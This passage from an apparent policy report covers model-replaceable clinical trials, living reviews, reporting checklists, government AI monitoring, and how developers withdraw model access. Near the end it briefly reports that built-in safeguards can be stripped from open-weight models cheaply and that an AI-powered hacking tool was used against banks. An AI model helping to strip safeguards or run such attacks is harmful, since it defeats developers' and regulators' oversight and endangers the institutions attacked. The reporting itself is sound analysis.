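Slow trials would lose less of their value if researchers could replace the model during the trial, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest. They would define the treatment as a role, such as "a chatbot that gives doctors a second opinion", and specify before the trial when they will switch models. Each new model would first have to pass a fixed safety test. Regulators already accept a similar idea for medical devices. In December 2024, the American Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance under which manufacturers can get advance approval of a plan for future changes to AI software.

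The trial must keep assigning people to the comparison group after each switch to a new model. If it compared patients treated with the new model in spring to patients treated without AI the previous autumn, a change of season or staff could look like an effect of the model.

Replacing the model also makes the result less precise. Suppose 800 patients take part, half of them with AI, and about half of all patients recover. The trial can measure the average effect of AI on recovery to within about 7 percentage points. If the researchers switch models halfway through, they can measure the new model's effect to within about 10 points, and the difference between the two models to within about 14. Narrowing that last figure to 7 would take four times as many patients. A replaceable-model trial is therefore much better at showing whether AI of this kind helps than whether the latest version helps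 more.

Living reviews shorten a later delay, which arises because an ordinary review collects the studies on a question once and then goes out of date. In a living review, the team repeats its search on a schedule, perhaps every three months, and adds what it finds. If updates come at regular intervals, the average reader sees a version that is half an interval old, so updating every three months instead of every two years cuts this part of the delay from 12 months to six weeks. It does not make the studies themselves any newer. The team should also report results separately for each model, because an average over GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 does not show how either one performs.

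Better reporting is the easiest fix. VERSIO-AI is a checklist for reporting studies of AI, and TRIPOD-LLM is a similar one for medical research on language models. The bibliometric studies show that such checklists most need to cover the exact model version, the dates of the tests, and whether the model had tools or a reasoning mode. Abstracts should also limit their conclusions to the version tested, rather than AI in general. Better reporting doesn't make a study newer, but it lets readers work out how old the study is without guessing the test date from the publication date.

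Checklists work only if journals enforce them. A 2012 Cochrane review found that medical journals that endorsed CONSORT, the main checklist for randomised trials, published somewhat more complete reports than other journals, but that many reports still left out important details. Editors could do more by refusing to send a paper to reviewers until it includes the model version and test dates.

### A 2021 proposal for government monitoring

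Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in 2021 that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI. Officials would use benchmarks and similar data to follow research progress and see which abilities were coming. They would also test systems already in use and track their effects on society. Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects. They expected three things, which we can now check against later events.

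The European Union's AI Act supports the argument that ordinary lawmaking would not keep up with AI. The European Commission's April 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT had reached millions of people.

They also expected that monitoring would let governments identify new threats quickly. This has come true for hacking, but not for effects on society. The British institute tested Mythos Preview before any public release and, with its American counterpart, reported on Kimi K3 within a week. In the cases described earlier, however, academics measured ChatGPT's effect on learning and a charity counted the abuse images. Governments set up testing for security risks but did much less to track what happens in schools or workplaces.

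Third, they expected better information to help governments steer AI. The evidence for this is mixed at best. Transformer argues that American vetting has little influence on outcomes, although the country produces the best models. The centre's experience in 2026 also shows that a government can build the capacity to measure and then stop sharing the results. For the public to benefit, a monitoring body needs a legal duty to publish, or at least a fixed deadline for explaining why it won't.

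Publication wouldn't guarantee neutrality either. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index showed a steady gap between American and Chinese models while CAISI reported a widening one. Such disagreements would be easier to spot if several bodies with different sponsors tested the models.

### Withdrawing access

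A developer can restrict or withdraw a released model only while it controls the servers that run the model. The options O'Brien and colleagues list include banning users, limiting how often people can use the model, blocking particular features or purposes, and shutting the model down.

Withdrawing a model gets harder as people come to depend on it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought the older model back for paying users within days, after many people complained. A hospital or a bank that has built a model into its software would need time to test a replacement. Developers can make withdrawal less disruptive by keeping an older version ready.

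Governments may also want a model withdrawn. In August 2026, a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) asked the administration what standards it uses when it limits access to advanced models. Without public standards, companies can't tell which test results would get a model withdrawn, so they may be less willing to let outsiders run tests.

Shutting down a hosted model stops others from collecting more of its outputs but doesn't remove what they have already learned from it. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities.

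Kimi K3 shows how quickly a developer can lose control over who uses its model. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. The company could still decide who used the model then. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (The Decoder, 2026) confirms that Moonshot later published the weights, so a customer banned from its service can now use another host or a private server. Safeguards built into the weights offer little protection, since the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

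The committee also describes attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could have closed the attacker's account if the attacker reached the model through the company's own service, but only the banks' defences could have stopped the attack if the attacker ran a downloaded copy.
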